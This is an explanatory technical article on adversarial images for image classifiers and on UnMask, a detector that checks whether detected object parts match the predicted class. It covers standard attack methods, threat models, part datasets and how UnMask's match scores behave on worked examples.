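# Detecting adversarial images by checking object parts and features against the predicted class

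## Adversarial images, detectors and what the attacker knows

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. An attacker can alter the pixels of a bicycle photograph so slightly that a person still sees the handlebar, wheels and saddle, but the classifier's output changes from "bicycle" to "bird". *UNMASK* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce UnMask, a detector that looks for object parts in the picture and compares them with the parts a bird should have. It raises an alarm if it finds wheels and a saddle instead of a beak and wings. Other detectors make similar comparisons using other evidence, such as visual attributes, text descriptions or the scene around the object.

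The altered photograph is an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. A benign image is one that nobody has attacked, whether or not the classifier gets it right. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, give a definition with two classifiers in it, the machine $f_1$ and a human annotator $f_2$. For an original image $x$ and its altered copy $x^*$,

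$$f_1(x) \neq f_1(x^*) \quad \text{and} \quad f_2(x) = f_2(x^*).$$

An altered image counts as adversarial only if a human would still give it the same label as the original. If someone paints out a bicycle and draws a bird in its place, both the human label and the classifier's output change, and the classifier is correct to output "bird".

Attacks of this general kind are older than modern image recognition. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. The landmark paper on such attacks against deep neural networks is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error and found that a hardly perceptible one was enough to fool the network. The same change could also fool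 a second network trained on different photographs.

### Perturbation limits

Researchers use the size of the change in pixel values as a rough measure of how different two images look to a person, because nobody can compute that exactly. A colour photograph usually stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change in any one of these numbers. Under an L-infinity limit of 8, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write the same limit as 8/255.

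The L2 distance combines all the changes to an image into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains that this distance stays small when many pixels change a little, and it grows when a few pixels change a lot. L2 and L-infinity distances are on different scales. If each of $N$ values shifts by $\epsilon$, the L-infinity distance is $\epsilon$ and the L2 distance is $\epsilon\sqrt{N}$. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so a uniform shift of 8 gives an L2 distance of about 3,100. Freitas and colleagues give 300 to 900 as the typical range for L2 limits. With a limit of 600 on an image of that size, an attacker could shift every value by about 1.5, or change five values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest alone. An L2 limit of 600 is therefore not harsher than an L-infinity limit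 of 16 just because the number is bigger.

Both limits are proxies for the requirement that a person still sees the right object, and they only work when they are small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniform grey, which would fool a person as well as every classifier. A success rate for an attack or a defence therefore means little unless the limit is reported with it.

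### How an attacker finds the change

During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust the network's weights to reduce it. An attacker with access to the network can keep the weights fixed and calculate the gradient for the pixels instead, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.

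Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It shifts every pixel value by the full limit, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. One network they tested misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a defender can't rely on low confidence to detect them. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

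Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one, and recomputes the gradient after each. With $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps, $y$ for the correct label, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the limit, and $\Pi$ is the projection that gives the method its name. After each step, the projection moves any value outside the limit back to the edge. With a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a value that starts at 120 might rise through 122, 124 and 126 to 128, but no further. Mądry and colleagues start the search from a random point inside the allowed region. They ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of five test images, and the final losses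 were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its type.

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, adds a memory of earlier steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total $g$ of the gradients and step in the direction of the total:

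$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight the momentum gives to earlier gradients, from none at 0 to as much as the latest gradient at 1. Dividing each gradient by its total size keeps one unusually steep step from outweighing the others. To stay within an L-infinity limit, the attacker sets $\alpha$ to that limit divided by the planned number of steps.

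Momentum helps because a plain iterative attack tends to fit too closely to the network it works on. Dong and colleagues crafted images against a network called Inception v3, with a limit of 16. The plain and momentum versions both fooled that network every time. On another network, Inception v4, the plain version succeeded on 22.8% of images and the momentum version on 48.8%. This effect on other networks, called transfer, matters for detectors that look for parts, because the component that finds the parts is usually a neural network too and receives the same altered image. An attack can degrade that component even if the attacker doesn't know it exists.

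Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which push the image away from its correct label without specifying which wrong label it gets. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, puts it in place of $y$, and subtracts the step instead of adding it to lower the loss for that label. Freitas and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. This restriction matters for a detector that compares parts, because an attacker who can choose the label could relabel a dog as a cat, which also has ears, a nose and paws.

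### Robust classification, detection and correction

A defender can try to make the classifier itself withstand attack. The main way to do so is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images paired with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

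The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change $\delta$ that does the most harm, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this harm low on average. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights on the results. A weak attack cannot replace PGD in the inner loop. When larger changes were allowed, networks trained on images from the one-step method learned the narrow range of changes it produces and remained defenceless against PGD.

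Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the design that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% after normal training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of benign images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 8. The model now ranked first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reaches 93.68% on benign CIFAR-10 images and 73.71% under attack at the same limit. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a widely accepted combination of four methods. Accuracy has improved a good deal on both benign and attacked images, but the leading model needed 300 million extra synthetic images in training and still misclassifies more than a quarter of attacked images.

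Detection adds a separate check to a classifier without changing it. The classifier is called the protected classifier, and the detector outputs only whether an image looks attacked. Many detectors look for unusual statistics inside the protected classifier. *GraphRectify* (2026) lists several, including methods that estimate how unusual an image's internal activations are for its class. UnMask instead looks for features a person could name. With either approach, someone has to decide what to do with a flagged image. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers who reviewed 4,600 of these cases found 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images rather than computed gradients.

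NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial images is, in general, as hard as building a robust defence against them.

Correction goes beyond detection by replacing the wrong label with the right one. A detector can flag the bicycle by establishing only that wheels and a saddle don't belong to a bird. To correct the label, it must also work out what they do belong to, and a motorbike has wheels too. A detector can therefore be good at catching attacks but poor at correcting the labels. The percentages reported for the three kinds of defence aren't comparable, because a detection rate is the share of attacks flagged, while robust accuracy and correction rate are shares of images labelled correctly.

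### What the attacker knows

Every one of these figures depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. Freitas and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence, and can tailor the attack to both.
- In a gray-box attack, the attacker has full access to the classifier and no information about the defence.
- In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to neither.

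Black-box attackers can still build a substitute network, attack that, and rely on the resulting images to fool the target too. NIST reports that if attackers can submit images and see the target's outputs, recent methods succeed with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000.

*UnMask* tests only gray-box attacks, but other sources define the term differently. NIST uses it for anything between white-box and black-box, including an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights. Serban and colleagues report a usage in which the attacker has only partial knowledge of the model, which makes that attacker weaker than the one in *UnMask*. The meaning of "white-box" also varies. *VoteAlign* (2026) tests detectors on images made with white-box access to the classifier and meant only to fool it, which is a gray-box test in *UnMask*'s terms. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time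 Canaries* (2026), white-box access includes the defence mechanism. Whether an attack took the detector into account is therefore more informative than the experiment's label.

In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. PGD and MI-FGSM use the protected classifier's loss, which has no term for object parts or the detector's output. They search only for an image that fools the classifier, so if that image also evades the detector, it does so by chance. An attacker who knows about the detector can add it to the objective and search for an image that fools both. This is called a detector-aware attack or, in much of the literature, an adaptive attack. Freitas and colleagues argue that this attacker's task is much harder, because changing one label is easier than changing every part in the picture at the same time. They may be right, but their experiments don't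 test this, and a high detection rate against gray-box attacks is not evidence for or against it. Caution is reasonable because, as NIST observes, researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

Gray-box results are still useful because a real attacker might know the classifier but not the detector, for example if a company builds on a publicly available classifier and keeps its detector private. They also serve as a minimum standard, since a detector that misses attacks made without knowledge of it is unlikely to catch attacks made with that knowledge.

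### Agreement between the label and the picture

Detectors that check parts and features all assume that a correct label agrees with what is visible. If the object is a bird, a separate check of the picture should find a beak, a wing or a tail. An attack that works only on the label can make the classifier output "bird" for a photograph of a vehicle, but the photograph still shows wheels and none of the bird's parts. The detector measures this disagreement and raises an alarm when it is large enough.

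In the definition by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, a human annotator examined the image separately. A detector has to use a machine for this, and the machine can make errors, such as missing a wheel in an ordinary photograph. Its findings can also disagree with the classifier's label when there is no attack. A classifier may mistake a bicycle in an unaltered photograph for a bird because the picture is dark or the angle is odd. The detector would then be right that the label doesn't fit, but the alarm counts as a false positive because the image is benign.

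## Object parts as evidence, and how a model learns to find them

Comparing a label with the visible parts only works if the parts survive the attack and a model can still find them. Freitas and colleagues argue that object parts survive because they are "robust features". The term comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), who propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exist because classifiers rely partly on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour a tail or a pair of ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

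### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. One such function might measure how furry a picture looks. They use only two classes, with a label $y$ of $+1$ for one (bicycle, say) and $-1$ for the other (bird), and they rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

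$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the labelled images come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature's sign matches the label, so a larger $\rho$ means a closer link between the two. A useful feature is $\gamma$-robust, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays useful after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to each image:

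$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma.$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains every change $\delta$ the attacker may make to $x$, such as all those within an L-infinity limit of 8. The $\inf$ is the lowest value the attacker can reach.

Suppose a wheel-measuring feature equals $+1$ on every bicycle and $-1$ on every bird, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.3. The product of feature and label never falls below 0.7, so the feature is robust with $\gamma = 0.7$. A faint texture might have an average product of 0.4, which makes it useful. If the attacker can shift it by 1.2 in every image, the average drops to $-0.8$ and the texture indicates the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature. Robustness depends on the limit, and the wheel feature would also fail if a looser limit allowed a shift of 1.5.

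To show that non-robust features carry real information, researchers altered training images slightly so that a standard classifier put them in a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. Every label now looked wrong to a person, but a new classifier trained on these images was accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. It must therefore have learned from patterns that people don't notice.

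Researchers still dispute how much the theory explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one model's weights without adding or removing any feature of the data, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. A part-based detector can work even if the theory is incomplete. It may do better against bugs, because the separate model that finds the parts may not share the classifier's blind spots.

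### From robust features to parts with names

The robust features that Ilyas and colleagues worked with were unnamed activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. The evidence for their robustness was that a second network, trained in the ordinary way on images rebuilt from them, resisted attack. Freitas and colleagues reuse the equation that describes this rebuilt dataset, but they replace the activations with object parts, such as wheels and beaks, that human annotators outlined in PASCAL-Part, a collection of labelled photographs. They call these parts robust without evaluating the second formula for any of them, so their robustness is an assumption.

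In an earlier version of the work, *Extracting Knowledge For Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep Learning*, Freitas, Chen and Chau (2019) describe the same part-finding model trained on the same masks, but call the parts "building blocks" and don't mention robust features. They added the theory about robust features later, and it didn't change how the model learns to find parts. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) make the same assumption in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, giving the wheels and windows of a car as examples of robust features, also without measuring them.

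The assumption is reasonable for a person, who will still see a wheel after every pixel value has changed by up to 8. But UnMask relies on a network to detect the wheel, and that network's output can change while the wheel stays plainly visible. Freitas and colleagues say on their code page that they trained this network for 40 passes through the images with basic data augmentation, and they mention no adversarial training. The annotators' masks show the network where each wheel is, but not which patterns inside the outline to rely on, so it could learn a fragile texture as easily as a round shape.

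*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) gives another reason to distinguish nameable features from robust ones. It hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, an attacker could exploit a nose detector even though people can easily name what it detects.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) notes in its review of earlier work that networks that locate objects are open to attack. These networks can also report objects that aren't there. In one case in *DetectorDetective* (2022), such a network finds several in the background of an attacked image.

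UnMask's results indirectly test whether attacks on the classifier also fool the network that finds the parts. In one set of three classes, with a standard network, ResNet50, as the protected classifier, UnMask gave the correct label for 94% of benign images. Under MI-FGSM attacks this fell to 82% at an L-infinity limit of 8 and 68% at a limit of 16. These were gray-box attacks, so the drop suggests that the attacks transferred to the part-finding network. Freitas and colleagues suspect that better transfer is also why MI-FGSM does more damage than PGD. With L2 limits of 300 and 600, accuracy stayed at 92% and 91%. Part detection therefore seems fairly robust to small changes computed for a different network, and less robust to larger ones.

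### The part extractor

UnMask's part extractor, the model that finds the parts, is a Mask R-CNN. This widely used network draws a box around each thing it recognises, names it, and marks which pixels belong to it. Researchers usually train it on whole objects, but Freitas and colleagues trained it on parts, so one training example might be a photograph of a bicycle with the pixels of one wheel marked. The extractor treats each part independently and doesn't check whether a wheel and a saddle belong to the same object.

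Freitas and colleagues used 9,323 PASCAL-Part images with 180,423 part masks, or about 19 per image, and set aside a tenth of the images for validation and another tenth for testing. The original labels include 18 kinds of leg, such as "right front lower leg" and "left back upper leg", which they merged into "leg". After similar mergers, 44 part types remained. Merging makes the extractor's job easier and does little harm to the detector, because UnMask only records whether a part is present. However, a bird's leg and a horse's leg now count as the same evidence.

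The conversion also mislabelled the handlebars of bicycles and motorbikes as "hand". Freitas and colleagues point out that this had little effect because neither class appears in their experiments. Their main example, a bicycle classified as a bird, is therefore an illustration and not a case they tested.

### What an average precision of 0.56 means

Freitas and colleagues report a mean average precision of 0.56 for the extractor. To calculate such a figure, an evaluator first needs a rule for when a predicted mask $A$ matches a true mask $B$. The usual measure is intersection over union,

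$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the area that the masks share divided by the area that they cover together. A prediction counts as correct if this exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. The evaluator then goes down the list of predictions from the most to the least confident. At each point, precision is the share of reported parts that are real, and recall is the share of real parts found so far. Average precision combines the precision at every level of recall into one number, and the mean is taken over all part types.

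An extractor can score 0.56 because it misses parts or because it reports parts that aren't there, so the score isn't the percentage of parts it finds. An extractor that found 56% of the wheels and never reported a false one would score 0.56 on wheels, and so would one that found every wheel but was wrong in 44% of its reports at every level of confidence. Both kinds of error weaken the match on a benign image and can cause a false alarm, but a falsely reported part can also hide an attack, for example if the extractor reports a beak on a bicycle that the classifier has labelled "bird".

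The score can understate how well the model finds parts for UnMask's purposes. A sloppy outline or a missed second wheel lowers it, although one roughly located wheel is enough to show that wheels are present. The score can also overstate performance, or at least be a poor guide to it. Freitas and colleagues measured it on PASCAL-Part but tested the detector on photographs from Flickr, and a mean over all the part types can hide poor results on some of them. They also don't state the overlap threshold, which can change the score a great deal.

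The extractor processes up to four images per second on a single graphics processor. It is the slowest component of UnMask, so it limits the speed of the whole system, but adding processors would increase that speed.

### The class-feature matrix

The detector also needs to know which parts a bird or a car is supposed to have. Freitas and colleagues put this into a table, the class-feature matrix, with a column for each of PASCAL-Part's 20 object classes and a row for each part. A mark means that the class has the part. When the classifier outputs "bird", UnMask looks up the bird column to get the expected parts, and then scores how well the extracted parts match them. Part of the matrix looks like this:

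| Part | Bird | Car | Cat | Dog | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | yes | | | | |
| Ear | | | yes | yes | |
| Eye | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Head | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
| Headlight | | yes | | | yes |
| Mirror | | yes | | | |
| Muzzle | | | | yes | |
| Nose | | | yes | yes | |
| Paw | | | yes | yes | |

In these rows, only the muzzle separates a dog from a cat, so missing that part can make them indistinguishable. The matrix also lists a "head" for the train in the same row as the heads of animals, although a train's head looks nothing like an animal's. Shared names like this make classes seem more similar than they are.

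Every entry is yes or no, so the matrix doesn't record that a beak is much better evidence for a bird than an eye is, or how often each part is visible. Even a perfect extractor would therefore produce some mismatches on benign images. For example, it would find no headlights in a photo of a car taken from behind.

### The cost of labelling more classes

Twenty classes are very few for an image classifier. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection for training and testing classifiers, has 1,000. Its classes had no complete set of part labels until Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, labelled 100 images for each. They compare the result with earlier datasets, including PACO, which mostly covers common tools, and PartImageNet, which mostly covers animals:

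| Dataset | Object classes | Part types | Images | Part masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 | 193 | 19,000 | 363,500 |
| PACO | 75 | 456 | 76,700 | 641,400 |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 609 | 24,000 | 112,000 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 3,308 | 100,000 | 406,400 |

Their counts for PASCAL-Part are about twice the number of images and masks that Freitas and colleagues used.

Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on PartImageNet++. Li and colleagues kept existing labels for 90 classes, so those hours went into the other 910, an average of almost nine hours per class and a little over five minutes per image. Ten volunteers helped to choose the parts, and five inspectors checked the results. That much work is reasonable for a shared research dataset, but it would be a burden for anyone protecting a classifier with its own unusual classes. Freitas, Chen and Chau said in 2019 that they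 were working to reduce UnMask's dependence on expensive annotation, but the 2020 version still trains on the same masks.

To decide what counted as a part, Li and colleagues began with Wikidata, a public knowledge base, which divides a hammer into handle, striker and hammerhead. Where Wikidata gave no clear division, they asked the volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. For most four-legged animals the answer was head, body, foot and tail, with horns added for a ram. They aimed for three to eight parts per class, which sometimes required less natural divisions, such as splitting the stick of a maraca into a joint and a handle. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so they labelled the whole animal as its only part, and checking the parts of such a class amounts to running a second classifier.

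Of the 100,000 images, 46% reportedly have only one or two part masks, and another 45% have three or four. These percentages probably count kinds of part rather than individual masks, because the 406,364 masks average about four per image, more than the percentages would otherwise allow. When an image has only one or two kinds of part, failing to detect one removes half or all of the evidence.

Part types in PartImageNet++ are specific to a class, so a cat's head and a bird's head are separate types, while UnMask has one type for both. Separate types would solve the problem of the train's head and make a cat's head strong evidence against the label "bird". But the extractor would then have to recognise the animal to name the part, which makes its task more like the classifier's. An attack that makes the classifier label a cat as a bird might then be more likely to make the extractor label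 the cat's head as a bird's head.

Even with all these labels, parts are harder to find than objects. Li and colleagues trained several versions of Mask R-CNN and a related network on PartImageNet++. Averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, average precision was 28.2 to 32.0 out of 100 for part masks and above 50 for whole objects. At a threshold of 0.5 alone, the part scores were 45.8 to 47.4, so a figure like UnMask's 0.56 depends heavily on the overlap required.

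In a separate experiment, a stronger network scored 37.2, which rose to 40.7 when Li and colleagues discarded every predicted part that didn't belong to the image's true class. They could do this because they already knew the classes of the images they were labelling. A detector only has the classifier's label, which may be wrong. If it filtered parts by the label "bird", it would discard any wheels, which should count as evidence that the label is wrong.

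### Finding parts from their names

Open-vocabulary segmenters might avoid the cost of annotating parts. They take the name of a part as text and mark the matching pixels, even for objects that had no part labels in training. Li and colleagues tried an early one, VLPart, whose training data included PASCAL-Part, PartImageNet and PACO. It gave roughly sensible results for parts it had trained on but failed on unfamiliar objects. They also tried SAM, a general segmentation model from Meta. It followed clear edges well but did poorly where parts blend into each other, as on a camel, and its masks had no part names. These results are example pictures chosen by researchers who had an interest in promoting their own dataset, but VLPart's measured scores are also low.

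Newer models find parts much more accurately. *PartConcepts* (Kuruvilla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) adapts an image generator so that a phrase such as "left ear" becomes a single token trained to attend to the right region. On a version of PASCAL-Part with 116 part types, the model reaches an average intersection over union of 49.7 out of 100 for classes it hadn't trained on, against 18.7 for VLPart. When trained on PartImageNet instead and tested on the same PASCAL-Part benchmark, it scored 30.0, against 22.9 for the best earlier method listed in the paper. A score of 30.0 is still a weak basis for deciding whether a part is present.

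Both of the PASCAL-Part scores for unfamiliar classes come from tests in which the model is given the object's true outline and class. *PCA-Seg* (2026) tests segmenters with and without this information. On unfamiliar classes in PASCAL-Part, its own model scores 47.1 with it and 43.5 without it. On ADE20K-Part-234, which has 234 part types, the score falls from 48.2 to 19.2. The lower scores are the relevant ones for a detector, which won't have the true outline and class. PCA-Seg's model also takes 0.89 seconds per image, compared with about a quarter of a second for UnMask's extractor on older hardware.

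Meta's latest SAM model, *SAM 3* (2025), accepts short noun phrases and, as *SAM3-I* (2025) explains, marks every matching instance in an image. In principle, a user could prompt it with "wheel" or "beak" instead of training a part extractor. Its developers say it generally works well on new material but benefits from further training in niche domains, and object parts may well be one. *Rethinking Intermediate Representation for VLM-based Robot Manipulation* (2025) reports that leading segmentation models struggled with parts such as the opening of a teapot or the stem of a flower. Its method retrieves a few labelled example images for each part, which still requires annotation, but far less than labelling thousands of images would.

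Someone would still have to write the class-feature matrix for such a detector, and the prompts would have to cover the parts of every class. If the detector searched only for the parts of the predicted class, it could detect that an image classified as a bird has no beak, but it would miss any wheels in the image.

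## Scoring the match between extracted and expected parts

UnMask reduces the comparison between the extracted parts and the expected parts to a single number.

### The decision, step by step

As Freitas and colleagues describe it, UnMask processes an image $x$ as follows:

1. The protected classifier $M$ names a class, $\hat{y} = M(x)$.
2. The part extractor $K$ finds a set of parts, $f_r = K(x)$.
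3. UnMask looks up the expected parts of the named class in the class-feature matrix $V$, which gives $f_e = V[\hat{y}]$.
4. It calculates how similar the two sets are and compares the result with a threshold $t$.

The classifier and the extractor both need only the image, so they can run at the same time. The measure of similarity is the Jaccard similarity. Xiong (2021), in *Adversarial Detection and Defense in Deep learning*, a master's thesis that builds on UnMask, defines it as the size of the two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union:

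$$s = \frac{|f_r \cap f_e|}{|f_r \cup f_e|}.$$

This is the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either set. It equals 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. UnMask then takes the Jaccard distance, $d = 1 - s$, and applies the rule

$$\text{adversarial if } d \geq t, \qquad \text{benign if } d < t.$$

This is the rule in the paper's pseudocode, Algorithm 1. In the paper's prose, the inequality is reversed, so an image counts as benign if the distance is greater than the threshold. That would accept the images that match worst. Xiong's prose contains the same error. In the 2019 version, Freitas and colleagues correctly call an image benign if its similarity is high enough.

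The UnMask paper reports how many attacks and how many benign images the method flags at different values of $t$, but doesn't recommend a value. A lower $t$ flags more of both.

The score moves in steps, because it is a ratio of small whole numbers. A bird has nine expected parts, so if the extractor reports no false ones, the score can only be a multiple of one ninth. Raising $t$ from 0.57 to 0.66 would then change nothing for images labelled "bird". The steps are much larger for classes with few parts. A bottle has only a body and a cap, so the score falls to 0.5 if the cap is hidden. A person has 13 parts, and losing one leaves a score of 0.92. A single threshold is therefore much stricter for classes with few parts. With $t$ at 0.5, UnMask would flag a bottle if one part were missing, but a person only if seven were.

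### A bicycle, a half-hidden bird and a bus

The part lists used for these numbers come from *pascal parts*, a page by Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014), and UnMask merged some of the parts. After merging, a bird has nine parts: beak, eye, foot, head, leg, neck, tail, torso and wing.

Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a bicycle as a bird, and the extractor finds a wheel, a saddle and a handlebar. The extracted parts and the bird's expected parts include 12 different parts in total and have none in common, so $s = 0/12 = 0$ and $d = 1$. UnMask raises an alarm at any threshold up to 1. With the correct label, $s$ would be $3/4 = 0.75$, because the bicycle's list contains only those three parts and a headlight. The illustration in the UnMask paper also includes a frame and pedals, but PASCAL-Part has no labels for them.

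Given an unaltered photograph of a bird behind some leaves, the classifier might correctly output "bird" and the extractor might correctly find only the beak, eye and head. All three are bird parts, but the union contains nine parts, so $s = 3/9 = 0.33$ and $d = 0.67$. With $t$ at 0.6, UnMask flags the photograph even though neither model made a mistake.

In the third case, an attack makes the classifier label a bus as a car. PASCAL-Part gives these two classes identical lists, which come to 11 parts in UnMask: door, front side, headlight, licence plate, mirror, wheel, window, and the left, right, back and top of the vehicle. A photograph taken at street level from the front left might show eight of them. The score is then 8/11, or 0.73, whether the label is "bus" or "car". Any other set of extracted parts would also score the same under both labels, so no threshold can separate the attacked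 image from the original. UnMask will flag the attacked bus only if it would have flagged the unaltered one, or if the attack also disturbs the extractor. Cows and sheep also have identical lists in PASCAL-Part.

The vehicle lists also limit the scores of benign images. No ordinary photograph shows both the left and the right of a car, or both its front and its back, so a car can show at most nine of its 11 parts and score 0.82. The seven parts of a train are a head, a headlight and five sides of a coach. A photograph from a station platform may show only the head, the headlight and one side, so a train in plain view would score 3/7, or 0.43, which isn't much higher than the score for the bird behind the leaves.

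### Leaving hidden parts out of the score

The bird scores badly because Jaccard similarity counts every expected part that the extractor doesn't find. One alternative divides by the number of extracted parts only:

$$c = \frac{|f_r \cap f_e|}{|f_r|}.$$

This is the share of the extracted parts that belong to the predicted class. Missing parts don't lower it, but parts that don't belong still do. The two measures give the following results if the extractor makes no errors:

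| Photograph | Label | Parts found | Parts shared with the label | Jaccard, $s$ | Share of found parts, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Bird | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird behind leaves | Bird | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dog, fully visible | Bird | 10 | 6 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Bus from the front left | Car | 8 | 8 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Cat, fully visible | Dog | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Person, only the head found | Train | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |

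The second and third rows show the advantage of $c$ over Jaccard similarity. Under Jaccard similarity, a dog labelled as a bird scores higher than a real bird behind leaves, because a dog also has an eye, a head, a leg, a neck, a tail and a torso. Any threshold that flags the dog therefore also flags the bird. With $c$, the bird scores 1 and the dog 0.6, so a threshold between them flags only the dog.

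In the last row, a person's head counts as full agreement with "train", because the matrix also lists a head for trains and $c$ does not penalize the missing coaches and headlight. The fewer parts the extractor finds, the more easily they can all match the predicted class. A detector could guard against this by requiring, say, at least three extracted parts before trusting a high score, but it would then be unable to assess many small or distant objects.

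The alternative, $c$, is also more sensitive than Jaccard similarity to parts that the extractor reports by mistake. If the extractor adds a false wheel to the three parts of the half-hidden bird, $c$ drops from 1 to 0.75, while Jaccard similarity drops only from 0.33 to 0.30. This sensitivity matters because UnMask's extractor is error-prone. For the cat labelled as a dog, $c$ does not reveal the error, and Jaccard similarity is lower only because the muzzle is missing.

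Neither formula can distinguish a part that is out of view from one that the object doesn't have, though a person looking at the photograph usually can. If a bird's head is in plain view and has no beak, something is wrong, whereas a missing foot is only weak evidence of a problem. A detector would need data on which parts tend to be visible together to use such evidence, and the class-feature matrix doesn't record this.

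### Part match and class overlap

Freitas and colleagues use "feature overlap" for two different quantities. The first is the part match, the score $s$ that compares the parts found in an image with the parts of its predicted class. They mean this one when they write that "low feature overlap signals an attack". The second is the class overlap, the share of parts in a set of classes that belong to more than one class, which doesn't depend on any image. A high part match suggests that an image is benign, while a high class overlap makes detection harder.

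Freitas and colleagues tested UnMask on four sets of classes and published the total number of parts and the class overlap for each. They don't spell out the formula, but counting shared parts in the PASCAL-Part lists and dividing by the total reproduces all four percentages:

| Classes in the set | Parts in more than one class | All parts | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, person, train | 2 | 29 | 6.89% |
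| Bottle, car, dog, person, train | 8 | 34 | 23.53% |
| Bird, car, dog, person, train | 10 | 34 | 29.41% |
| Bird, dog, person | 9 | 18 | 50.00% |

The two shared parts in the first set are the headlight, which cars and trains both have, and the "head", which refers to both a person's head and the front of a train. If the front of a train had a different name, the class overlap would be 1 in 30, or 3.3%.

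Attacks are harder to detect when classes share parts, because attacked images then score closer to benign ones. In the set of cars, people and trains, any two classes share at most one part. If the extractor makes no false reports, an attacked image can score at most 1/7, or 0.14. This happens when the extractor finds only a person's head or a car's headlight and the label is "train". A threshold of $t = 0.8$ would catch every such attack. It would also pass any benign train with two visible parts and any benign car or person with three, so many parts can be hidden without causing a false alarm.

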